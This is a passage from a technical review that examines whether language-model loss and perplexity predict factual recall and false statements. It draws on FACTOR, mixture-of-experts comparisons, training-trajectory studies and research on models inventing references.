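A model can give a true sentence the highest probability and still write false ones, so Muhlgay and colleagues had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B continue articles from the point where the true sentence and a false version diverge. For each model, they used 100 pairs in which it had given the true sentence the higher probability and 100 in which it had not. Each model wrote three continuations per pair, for 1,200 in total. They dropped 14.5% of these because the text was badly formed or the false version did not contradict the true one. People then labeled the rest as true, false or neutral with respect to the fact in question. The percentages in the table are weighted by how often each model gave the true sentence the highest probability in the full test.

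| | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| FACTOR accuracy | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Continuations that state the fact correctly | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Continuations that contradict it | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Neutral continuations | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| True share after leaving out neutral ones | 24.8% | 38.8% |

The last row is the main result, and Muhlgay and colleagues conclude from it that FACTOR is a better guide to factuality than perplexity. But that row leaves out more than half of the continuations. When they are included, OPT-66B states the fact correctly much more often than GPT-J-6B, yet contradicts it almost as often as GPT-J-6B does. A larger share of OPT-66B's statements are therefore true, but both models make nearly the same number of false statements per continuation, as their perplexities would suggest. Whether perplexity failed here depends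 on which of these two measures is used.

The sample is also small. If the exclusions were spread evenly, about 230 statements that were either true or false remained for each model, many of them from the same passages. The clearest result comes from comparing OPT-66B's statements with each other. They were true 46.6% of the time on pairs where the model had preferred the true sentence and 4.6% of the time on the others, so its preferences between sentences were closely related to what it wrote.

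Muhlgay and colleagues also tested models with access to a search program. After every eight tokens, the program searched Wikipedia, excluding the test articles, for a passage that matched the last 32 tokens and placed it before the text. Because the model can look things up, this no longer tests factual recall, but researchers often use perplexity to judge such systems. FACTOR accuracy rose for every model tested this way, but by a smaller percentage than perplexity had improved in an earlier study of the same method. A likely reason is that a related passage makes names and phrasing easier to predict even if it does not contain the fact. The comparison is loose, however, because the perplexities came from a different set of Wikipedia articles and a percentage improvement in perplexity is not equivalent to the same percentage improvement in accuracy.

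### Models of similar size

Comparing models of similar size is a harder test for loss. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) compares about fifty versions of one model that differ in architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the network. Most have around 223 million parameters. All of them learned from the same web text by filling in missing passages, so the loss covers only those passages and is not strictly a next-token loss. Each version then received further training on three tasks: SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tests; XSum, a news summarization task; and WebQuestions, a set of factual questions to be answered from memory.

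Fedus and colleagues report Spearman rank correlations between low perplexity and high scores of 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. They suggest that improvements in perplexity may help less on tasks that require knowledge than on other tasks.

Noise in the WebQuestions scores could have the same effect. Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1/378, which suggests that the test has 378 questions. For a model that answers 23% of them correctly, the standard error is about two percentage points. The baseline model and a version with a slightly different formula inside its layers both have a loss of 1.838 nats, but they score 23.0% and 25.1%, a difference of eight questions.

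The results for models with nearly equal loss are more informative than the overall correlations. Nineteen models, including the baseline, have losses within 0.02 nats of 1.838. Among these nineteen, the rank correlation between low loss and high scores, calculated from the published results, is about 0.66 for SuperGLUE but essentially zero for WebQuestions. Even tiny differences in loss were therefore related to language comprehension. The result for factual questions is ambiguous because the nineteen WebQuestions scores lie between 22.8% and 25.1%, a range that chance alone could produce, so a weak relationship would have gone undetected. Over the full range of losses, from 1.758 to 2.385, models with lower loss clearly tend to answer more questions correctly, and the model with the lowest loss, a mixture-of-experts model, answered the most.

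### Training runs on a single curve

The strongest case for relying on loss comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of Dolma-3, a large text collection. Some runs used every document once, others repeated the same documents up to 64 times, and others added paraphrases written by a small language model. They plotted benchmark results against validation loss, measured in bits per byte on held-out Dolma-3 documents. Runs of every size and type fell on a single curve, and Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts a model's abilities regardless of how it was trained.

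The experiment did not test whether this holds for factual recall, because none of its accuracy scores measures recall in open-ended answers. The five accuracy tests are LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), RACE and SQuAD (answering questions about a given text) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). OpenBookQA is the closest to a test of factual knowledge, but it is multiple choice and also requires reasoning. The finding might not extend to factual recall, because a small sample repeated 64 times contains far fewer facts than a large sample used once, and models trained on them could make different factual errors even at the same loss.

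Qin and colleagues included TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but models this small get almost none of them right. They therefore measured bits per byte on the correct answer, which is a form of answer loss. On this measure, too, all the runs fall on one curve. Loss on general text therefore predicts answer loss on trivia, but this result doesn't show whether either loss predicts the number of correct answers. If the probability a model gives to the correct city rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its answer loss falls by 4.6 nats, but it will still almost always name a different city. Some of the improvement in answer loss may also come from learning what an answer to a trivia question looks like, as the earlier analysis by Schaeffer and Koyejo implies.

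The runs also had more in common than models from different developers usually do. They shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a source of training text, and the held-out documents came from the same source. The comparison between GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B did not control for training data in this way, which may be one reason it produced a reversal.

### The text on which loss is measured

Training data affects which subjects a model knows about. The GPT-Neo family did best on FACTOR questions from Wikipedia, with a top score of 58.0%, while the OPT family did best on questions from Reuters news articles, with a top score of 68.1%. Muhlgay and colleagues attribute this difference to the families' training data. Loss on a single type of text could not have predicted both results.

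Thrush and colleagues studied this systematically with 90 public models. They measured each model's bits per byte on pages from 9,841 websites and asked, for each site, how well the ranking of models by loss matched their ranking on a benchmark. Their coefficient is the average, over all pairs of models *k* and *l*, of

$$\operatorname{sign}(y_k-y_l)\,(r_k-r_l)$$

where *y* is a model's error on the benchmark and *r* is its position when the models are ranked by loss on that site, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The coefficient is positive if models with higher loss make more errors. It is easy to misread because its maximum is about 1/3 rather than 1, since two random positions between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average.

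In a later experiment, Thrush and colleagues used a different collection of web pages and the average of 22 benchmarks. The coefficients ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. On the best sites, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by benchmark score, while on the worst site the two rankings were slightly negatively correlated. When they used a collection already filtered to remove low-quality pages, the range narrowed to between 0.23 and 0.33. The language of a site is one obvious reason for such differences. In the first experiments, the method selected text that was about 99% English for each English benchmark, although English made up only 63% of the collection.

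Averaging the losses on all websites, without selecting among them, is a good way to rank a varied collection of models on science question benchmarks. The plain average accounted for 86% of the variation in how held-out models ranked on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For SciQ, another set of science questions, it accounted for 75%, the lowest figure among the eight benchmarks in the first experiments. Favoring the most informative sites raised these figures only to 89% and 78%, and neither increase was statistically significant by itself.

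None of the eight benchmarks counts false statements in open-ended answers or allows a model to decline, which limits what the results show about factual errors. The predictions were also worse for models with unusual training data, such as Microsoft's Phi models and models trained on code or on text generated by GPT-4, but not for models with unusual architectures. This suggests that loss on web text is a less reliable predictor for models trained on something other than typical web text.

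### Accuracy that stays flat as loss falls

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports that loss on a set of multiple-choice questions fell by 31%, from about 3.1 to 2.1 nats, between the smallest and largest OPT models in the study, while accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. The largest model has 240 times as many parameters as the smallest. Models from the Pythia family showed the same pattern. Marín concludes that the models learn to give wrong answers confidently, and that increasing their size beyond one or two billion parameters does little to improve performance on tasks that require knowledge.

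The evidence is too weak to support a conclusion about factual errors. The 250 questions came from the high school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra sections of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A model usually gets such a question wrong because it cannot do the calculation or proof, not because it lacks a fact such as someone's birthplace.

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If none of the models can solve the problems, accuracy will stay flat whatever happens to the loss. Marín interprets scores below 25% as a systematic bias toward wrong answers. A simpler possibility is that the models nearly always picked the same letter, and it was correct for 20% of the questions. That would produce the same flat score at every size.

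The loss also differs from that in most other studies because Marín measured it on the correct answers rather than general text. A fall from 3.1 to 2.1 nats means the typical probability of the correct answer rose from about 4.5% to 12%, which hardly fits the description of models becoming more confident in wrong answers. If the answers were single letters, assigning 25% to each of the four would have given a loss of 1.39 nats, lower than even the best model's. The improvement may then largely reflect models learning to reply with one of the four letters.

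Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the flat scores. Before an experiment that altered the models' internal calculations, OPT-2.7B scored 50.0% on MMLU questions and OPT-6.7B scored 43.8%. These scores match 8/16 and 7/16 after rounding, so the sample may have been tiny.

Marín ran these experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and acknowledges that the pattern may not extend to other models. It also fails to hold on other tests of the same model family. OPT's accuracy on Wikipedia facts in FACTOR rose from 46.6% at 2.7 billion parameters to 57.7% at 66 billion, well above the supposed ceiling. In Marín's own arithmetic test, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% as loss fell by 27%. The flat scores are better evidence that some tests were too hard for the models than that accuracy has a ceiling. When accuracy is near chance, it cannot show whether a model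 is improving, so Qin and colleagues used answer loss instead for trivia.

### Size and topic as predictors of invented references

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not measure loss. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and collected 8,913 references. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier against scholarly databases. A reference's score, from 0 to 1, depends on how many of these details are right and whether the work is relevant to the topic. Smith co-founded the service, but the other authors checked its accuracy. In that check, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it never approved an invented reference.

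Smith and colleagues call this factual recall, but it is closer to factual precision because each model chose which works to list. The prompt also instructed the models to provide ten references and nothing else, which discouraged them from indicating that they could recall fewer.

For 16 dense models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

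Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If quality starts at 0.50, a tenfold increase in model size would raise it to 0.81, while a tenfold increase in the number of works would raise it only to 0.61.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding topic raises this to 60%. Smith and colleagues write that the share rises to between 74% and 94% within individual families, but those figures come from fits of quality against size with only three to six models each. A comparable fit across all 16 models explains 79%, so looking within a family does not clearly improve the prediction.

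A model's average loss on a fixed set of documents is one number, so by itself it cannot predict how the model's scores vary by topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. Larger models gained mainly by covering less famous works. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, but eight were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

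Models of equal size could still score very differently. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps to factors such as training methods and data selection. Differences in loss might explain part of the gaps, but testing this would require measuring loss on the same models.

### Causes that change together

Larger models usually have lower loss, and developers often train them on more text. Newer models also tend to have better-selected training data. A correlation between loss and factual errors across finished models therefore cannot show which of these differences reduced the errors. Whatever lowers the loss may also teach the model facts. Alternatively, extra parameters may separately improve ordinary prediction and the storage of rare facts, in which case lowering the loss another way might leave the errors unchanged. More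 documents about obscure subjects could also reduce errors on those subjects while barely affecting the average loss.

These explanations make the same prediction when comparing a small model trained on little data with a large model trained on a lot, but different predictions for models with the same loss. Comparing GPT-J-6B with OPT-66B comes close to testing this. The larger model did better on facts, which fits the idea that parameters matter beyond their effect on loss. But the two models also had different training data, so this one pair cannot settle the question. A proper test needs models that reach the same loss on the same text and differ in only one respect.

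## Models with equal loss and different architectures

Researchers test whether loss alone determines factual recall by training models with different architectures on the same data and plotting each model's recall against its loss. If loss alone determines recall, all the models fall on one curve, and models with equal loss on the same text answer the same number of factual questions correctly. Most such tests compare dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which can have many more parameters without using more computation per token. Of the two main studies, one found that mixture-of-experts models recalled more facts at equal loss, while the other found that recall followed loss almost regardless of the number of experts. Either result is possible in principle, because the words that state facts make up only a small part of the average loss.

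### How mixture-of-experts models work

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these networks in a layer, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i(x)$, where $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

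$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The router learns during training along with the experts, so nobody has to decide which expert handles which subject.

A model's total parameters include all of its experts, while its active parameters are those it uses for a given token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) used only one expert per token in *Switch Transformers*. Their Switch-Base model has 7.4 billion total parameters but needs about as much computation per token as T5-Base, a dense model with 223 million. Sparsity is the share of experts that stay inactive, so a model that uses 2 of 8 experts has a sparsity of 75%, and one that uses 2 of 256 has 99.2%.

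### Why memorizing facts takes parameters

A model can work out the answer to a sum it has never seen, but it has to store an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, use a counting argument to show how many parameters this takes. There are $2^n$ possible sets of answers to $n$ arbitrary yes-or-no questions. A network with $W$ parameters of $c$ bits each can be in at most $2^{cW}$ different states, so to be able to store any set of answers, it needs

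$$W\ge \frac{n}{c}$$

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model can divide facts among its experts and use only one expert at a time. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, for random inputs of dimension $m$, a one-layer model with $K$ experts can memorize $n$ answers with about $n/K+Km$ active parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With a million answers, 100 dimensions and 100 experts, the model needs about 20,000 active parameters, compared with about a million for a dense model. Both models have about a million parameters in total. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a network.

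Some evidence suggests that real models divide facts this way. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which certain experts in a Qwen model specialized in pairs such as names and birthplaces or countries and capitals.

Extra experts do not help with every problem. Jelassi and colleagues also study the problem of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another in exactly two steps. A one-layer model needs a minimum width to solve this, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A narrower one-layer model cannot solve it, however many experts it has.

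"Mixture of Parrots" trained small models on two tasks. The first was to memorize phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, each with a random five-letter name and an eight-digit number. After training, each model had to give the numbers for 1,000 names from its book, and its score was the size of the largest book for which it got at least 90% exactly right. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total parameters, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts per token. One with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in 50-point graphs that were not in the training data. Adding experts helped little on this task, and performance depended mainly on active parameters.

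The phone books show how much a model can store, but they would be a poor test of whether models with equal loss know the same amount. Most of what a model can learn from a phone book is the numbers. Its loss on each number is about 18.4 nats if it guesses all eight digits and close to zero if it has memorized them, so two models with the same loss on the book should know roughly the same number of entries. On ordinary text, a model can also lower its loss by getting better at grammar, style or reasoning, so models with equal loss may know different amounts.

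### The first comparison on ordinary text

Fedus and colleagues compared Switch models with dense T5 models on web text. The models learned to fill in missing text and then received further training on each task, as in the comparison of about fifty architectures described above. TriviaQA tested knowledge of facts without supporting text, and SuperGLUE tested what Fedus and colleagues treat as reasoning.

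| | Loss after 500,000 steps (nats) | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (dense) | 1.556 | 24.5% | 75.1 |
| T5-Large (dense) | 1.350 | 29.5% | 82.7 |
| Switch-Base | 1.306 | 30.7% | 79.5 |
| Switch-Large | 1.177 | 36.9% | 84.7 |

Fedus and colleagues suggest, based on a plot of these and other models, that Switch models do better on TriviaQA than dense models with the same perplexity. On SuperGLUE, the dense models often did better, especially among the largest models. The researchers add that confirming this would take more data.

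The scores in the table only weakly support the claim about facts. T5-Large and Switch-Base have the most similar losses, and Switch-Base scores 1.2 points higher on TriviaQA, but its loss is also 0.044 nats lower. From T5-Base to T5-Large, the TriviaQA score rises by 5.0 points as the loss falls by 0.206 nats. At that rate, the lower loss alone would account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points. On SuperGLUE, Switch-Base scores 3.2 points lower than T5-Large despite its lower loss.

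Switch-Large scores about 3 points higher on TriviaQA than the same rate would predict. However, scores may rise faster at lower losses. T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.9% and had a loss of 1.095 after 500,000 steps. A straight line from T5-Large to T5-XXL gives 38.6% at Switch-Large's loss, which is above Switch-Large's actual score. This estimate is probably too high, because T5-XXL had trained for more than 500,000 steps when it scored 42.9%, so its loss would have been below 1.095. Switch-Large's advantage on facts could be real, or it could result from how one draws the curve for dense models.

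### Higher recall at the same perplexity

In a more direct test, Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens. The mixture-of-experts models had between 8 and 256 experts and used two per token. The researchers measured perplexity on 5,000 held-out sequences from the training mixture, and measured factual recall as the average score on five sets of questions, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They also tested these models on common-sense questions, and tested mathematics using separate models trained on mathematical text.

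Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models consistently scored higher on factual questions than dense models with the same perplexity. The two types scored about the same on common sense and mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model can reach a given loss either by memorizing more or by reasoning better, and that the mixture-of-experts architecture favors memorizing.

Their other results suggest the same. When they plotted recall against total parameters, dense and mixture-of-experts models fell on roughly the same curve, so the number of active parameters seemed to make little difference to recall. A mixture-of-experts model may need many more total parameters than a dense one to reach the same perplexity. If recall depends on total parameters, the mixture-of-experts model should know more facts at equal perplexity.

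The training data complicate this explanation because they included three copies of the training questions and answers from all five factual benchmarks, added to familiarize the models with the tasks. The test questions were different, but some may have covered the same facts. If so, a model that is better at memorizing its training questions would have an advantage that does not come from training on ordinary text. An experiment by Jelassi and colleagues with the mathematics models suggests that this is a real possibility. They compared accuracy on problems from the training data with accuracy on similar test problems. Among models with more than 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for mixture-of-experts models, even though each problem appeared only once in the training data.

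Wikipedia made up 19% of the training text, and the models were trained on it three times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated data more than dense models do, meaning that more of their improvement is limited to the repeated text. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore have memorized more of Wikipedia than a dense model with the same loss on held-out text. That model would then answer more questions correctly on the factual benchmarks, since most of the questions are about things found in Wikipedia.

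*MoRE* (2026) reuses the same recipe, including the benchmark training sets, and finds that a design with more experts lowers perplexity and matches or improves scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Because the designs differ in perplexity, the result does not show whether their recall would differ at equal perplexity.

### Recall that follows the loss

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts, 2 to 16 of them active, on 125 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, reference works, mathematics and a little code. They plotted error rates on several benchmarks against training loss for both final models and intermediate checkpoints.

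On TriviaQA, the error rate closely followed training loss and depended little on sparsity. The answer loss also fell steadily as training loss fell. Adding experts improved recall, but apparently only to the extent that it lowered training loss. The paper lists TriviaQA under reading comprehension in one place but treats it as a test of memory, and the standard version in the testing software it used supplies no text to read.

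In mathematics, by contrast, adding experts first raised accuracy and then lowered it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, even though training loss kept falling. At the same training loss, models that used more experts per token solved more problems. Accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for models trained on 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that in larger models each expert is trained on too little text to learn to reason well, though the extra capacity still helps store facts. The decline remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and when the models answered each problem 128 times and gave the most common answer. Programming tests showed the same pattern.

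Changing the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, gave similar results without changing the architecture. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at lower learning rates were better at reasoning, while recall was largely unaffected. In these experiments, loss predicted factual recall better than it predicted reasoning. This gives some support to using loss to predict factual errors, despite the usual objection that loss measures factual accuracy poorly.

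The version of a mixture-of-experts model with the lowest loss is not necessarily the best one. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) changed how a trained Qwen model weights the outputs of its experts. With six experts active, the setting with the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text did not have the highest score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. MMLU tests both knowledge and reasoning, so the disagreement could come from either.

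### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies conflict on both facts and mathematics. They agree more on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick plausible continuations, than their labels for it suggest. Jelassi and colleagues group it with common-sense tasks, on which the two types of model scored about equally on average at the same perplexity. Nakamura and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag follow the loss, though they classify it as a memory task.

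Differences in size may explain the conflicting results on mathematics. Jelassi and colleagues trained their largest models on about 30 tokens per parameter, so those models may never have reached the point at which Nakamura and colleagues found that more experts hurt performance. The conflicting results on facts are harder to explain because the studies differ in several ways.

| | Jelassi and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
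|---|---|---|
| Models | Dense, and 2 active experts out of 8 to 256 | 2 to 16 active experts out of 8 to 256, no separate dense models |
| Wikipedia in training text | 19%, read three times | About 3%, including Wikibooks |
| Benchmark training questions | Three copies | None from TriviaQA added separately |
| Measure of loss | Perplexity on held-out text | Loss on training text |
| Factual score | Average of five benchmarks | TriviaQA |
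| Recall at equal loss | Higher in mixture-of-experts models | About the same at every sparsity |

Perhaps every mixture-of-experts model recalls more facts than a dense model with equal loss, but further increases in sparsity make no difference. Nakamura and colleagues could not have detected this because they did not include dense models. One reason to doubt this possibility is that their least sparse models used at least half of their experts for every token, so these models would probably behave somewhat like dense ones.

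Repeated text could also explain the conflict. Nakamura and colleagues had more text available from each source than they used, so their models saw little of it twice. When nearly all the text is new, training loss is close to what the loss on held-out text would be. In the other study, held-out perplexity might not reflect what the models had memorized from repeated articles and questions. This explanation seems more likely because it requires only that mixture-of-experts models memorize repeated text more readily, which separate evidence supports. But neither study tested it. Nakamura and colleagues also included 9.2 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and questions with answers, so their models were trained on some questions too.

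An experiment could separate these explanations by training dense and mixture-of-experts models on two versions of the same text. One version would contain every document once and no benchmark questions, while the other would contain Wikipedia and the benchmark questions three times. Researchers would compare checkpoints with the same loss on a common set of held-out documents. If the mixture-of-experts models answered more factual questions correctly in both cases, the architecture would be responsible. If they did so only after training on repeated text, loss would still be a good guide to recall for models trained on each document once.

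TriviaQA is large enough for this purpose. The version that Nakamura and colleagues used has 17,944 questions, so for two models that answer about 28% correctly, the standard error of the difference is at most about half a percentage point. The researchers would also have to train each model several times, because two runs of the same design can differ by chance. They should count wrong answers separately from refusals. Both existing studies measure only how much a model gets right, so even a clear result on recall would not show whether models with equal loss make false statements equally often.

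## Facts gained and lost during training

While a model trains on varied text, its loss and its accuracy on factual questions usually improve together, although it may also state more falsehoods. This relationship is much less reliable when developers train a finished model further on a small set of documents. The loss on those documents can fall while the model forgets facts it learned earlier, and in some experiments the model also got worse at answering questions about the documents.

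### Which tokens improve as the loss falls

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied checkpoints of six OPT models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All six used the same tokenizer and trained on the same 300 billion tokens, including some repeats. The researchers measured validation perplexity on held-out text from the training sources, which included books, news and subtitles.

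To see what lay behind the falling average, they followed 102,350 individual tokens from a collection of old books. They took each token's perplexity at every checkpoint *i* after a chosen starting checkpoint *j* and fitted a straight line:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_i}{\text{PPL}_j}=\alpha+\beta\,(i-j)$$

If β, the trend in a token's perplexity, is significantly below zero, the model is still learning the token. If β is significantly above zero, the model is getting worse at predicting the token, which Xia and colleagues call forgetting. A token is "stagnated" if it shows neither trend and its perplexity starts and ends within 5% of its average. About 60% of tokens fall into one of these three groups. As training went on, the share of stagnated tokens grew and the other two shares shrank.

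The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Later improvements in the loss must come from other words, which probably include names and dates, but nobody counted how many of them state facts. Xia and colleagues looked for something that the tokens with rising perplexity had in common and found nothing. Larger models first became worse and then better at predicting many of the tokens that a model with 1.3 billion parameters became worse at predicting. With so many tokens, thousands would pass the significance test by chance, but chance would not make the same tokens follow the same course in models of different sizes.

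These changes followed nearly the same curve for different model sizes when plotted against validation perplexity instead of computing power. A small model and a large one with the same perplexity thus made similar predictions, even for most individual groups of tokens.

### Fluent text that larger models make less likely

Larger models give human-written text a higher probability than smaller models do. Xia and colleagues looked for text with the opposite pattern, but their first attempts failed. Larger models still had lower perplexity when some or all of the words were replaced with random tokens. They also gave a higher probability to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, so their lower loss did not come from making false answers less likely.

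They then wrote text by combining two models, with 125 million and 30 billion parameters. At each step they subtracted the large model's probability for every possible token from the small model's, discarded negative results and rescaled the rest to sum to 1:

$$p'(t)\propto\max\bigl(0,\;p_{\text{small}}(t)-p_{\text{large}}(t)\bigr)$$

Suppose that, after "The painter was born in", the small model gives a probability of 0.30 to a false city and 0.10 to the true one, while the large model gives them 0.10 and 0.60. Subtracting the large model's probabilities from the small model's gives 0.20 and −0.50, so the method can choose the false city but never the true one. It can also choose any other word that the large model gives a lower probability than the small model does, whether or not it makes the sentence false.

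Each text began with the first five tokens of a real document and continued for 50 more. Larger models had higher perplexity on these texts, and this held for model sizes that were not used to generate them and for GPT-Neo models, which were trained on different data. During training, the smallest model's perplexity on the texts kept falling, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model's fell and then rose. Xia and colleagues conclude that all models initially make such text more likely, and that only the larger ones later make it less likely. The evidence for both stages is clearest in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, because the larger models mostly showed the rise.

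The paper describes the texts as grammatical but "hallucinating", a judgment based on reading samples rather than checking facts. One sample begins "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great", which is odd but not false. Its narrator then goes to bed, wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. The reversal therefore shows that larger models learn to avoid implausible text. The result for wrong answer options makes it doubtful that they also learn to avoid plausible errors, such as a wrong birthplace.

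### Accuracy at equal perplexity

Xia and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They put two solved examples before each question and took the option with the highest probability, after adjusting for length, as the model's answer. Average accuracy followed almost the same curve at every model size when plotted against validation perplexity, but not when plotted against computing power or the amount of training text. Perplexity therefore predicted accuracy better than model size did.

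This agrees with the single curve that Qin and colleagues found, perhaps for the same reason. The OPT models differed in size but shared their training data, whereas the exception in the FACTOR results involved models trained on different data. Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship could be weaker across different training texts or in mixture-of-experts models. The BIG-Bench result is also an average over tasks that mostly don't test factual recall, and accuracy on individual tasks fluctuated considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

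Accuracy rose because the probabilities of right and wrong options moved apart. On twelve tasks where accuracy improves steadily with model size, both became more likely for most of training and separated only near the end. On six tasks where accuracy jumps at a certain size, it rose steeply once validation perplexity dropped below 8. Because right and wrong options can become more likely together, answer loss can improve without any gain in accuracy. If the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 10% and that of the best wrong answer from 4% to 20%, answer loss falls by 1.6 nats, but the model still gets the question wrong.

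### Facts that models learn late

*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) describes a similar process for names, based on tests of 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and the finished model. Fairly early in training, the right name was already among the model's ten most likely candidates, but the model still had to learn to rank it first. A model's loss on a name falls as the name moves up the list, but its answer becomes correct only when the name reaches first place.

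An average score can also hide which questions a model is learning to answer. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 16,239 multiple-choice questions using eight models that differed only in the year their training web pages were collected, from 2017 to 2024. For each question, they calculated each model's loss on the question and its correct answer, then divided the standard deviation of the eight losses by their mean. A high ratio suggests that the web covers the subject more in some years than in others.

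They then followed six other models through training. In the earliest checkpoints, accuracy was about the same on questions with high and low scores. By the end, it was higher on the high-scoring questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect accuracy earns 100. Part of this gap comes from differences in difficulty. Adjusting for the average loss and for how well the yearly models answered each question reduced the gap to 1.4 points and left it positive in only 22 combinations. The result is stronger for science and exam questions. On these, the more the loss on the correct answer varied between years relative to the loss on the wrong options, the more the correct answer gained on the strongest wrong option late in training.

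Models can gain different facts at different stages of training, even when average loss drops by the same amount. *LMEnt* (2025) found that its models acquired the most facts in the last interval of training, when the learning rate was lowest. So stopping a run because its loss has nearly leveled off could reduce factual recall by more than one would expect from the small remaining improvement in loss.

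### From repetition to invention

Most of the studies above count only right answers. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, also counted what models produced when they did not know enough. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each, and asked for 25 answers to every question. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. The models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers classified each answer as correct, invented, or a repetition of an earlier answer.

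Very early in training, after two to four billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. Pythia-12B and the OLMo models showed the same trend. Ivgi and colleagues did not compare these counts with the loss, but loss generally falls as a model trains on more text, so lower loss went with more invented facts in these runs.

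Whether the models got worse depends on the measure. The table gives made-up results for a question with ten correct answers.

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2 | 5 |
| Invented answers | 2 | 9 |
| Repetitions | 21 | 11 |
| Factual recall | 20% | 50% |
| Share of distinct answers that are true | 50% | 36% |

The later checkpoint has more factual knowledge and fails on 20 of the 25 lines, compared with 23 for the earlier one. But the way it fails has also changed. Its list contains more than four times as many false statements, and a reader can spot a repeated answer far more easily than an invented one.

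The prompts exaggerate the effect because a model cannot list 25 colors of the Olympic rings without repeating or inventing some. Falling loss may even encourage invention here. When a person writes "the following 25", 25 different items normally follow, so a model that predicts human text well should continue with something new. However, the pattern persisted when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt and compared Pythia models of different sizes. The average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones, while the number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

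Larger Pythia models also made more false claims in biographies of obscure people. Min and colleagues had found that larger models within a family usually get a higher share of their claims right. Both findings can be true if the larger models make more claims overall.

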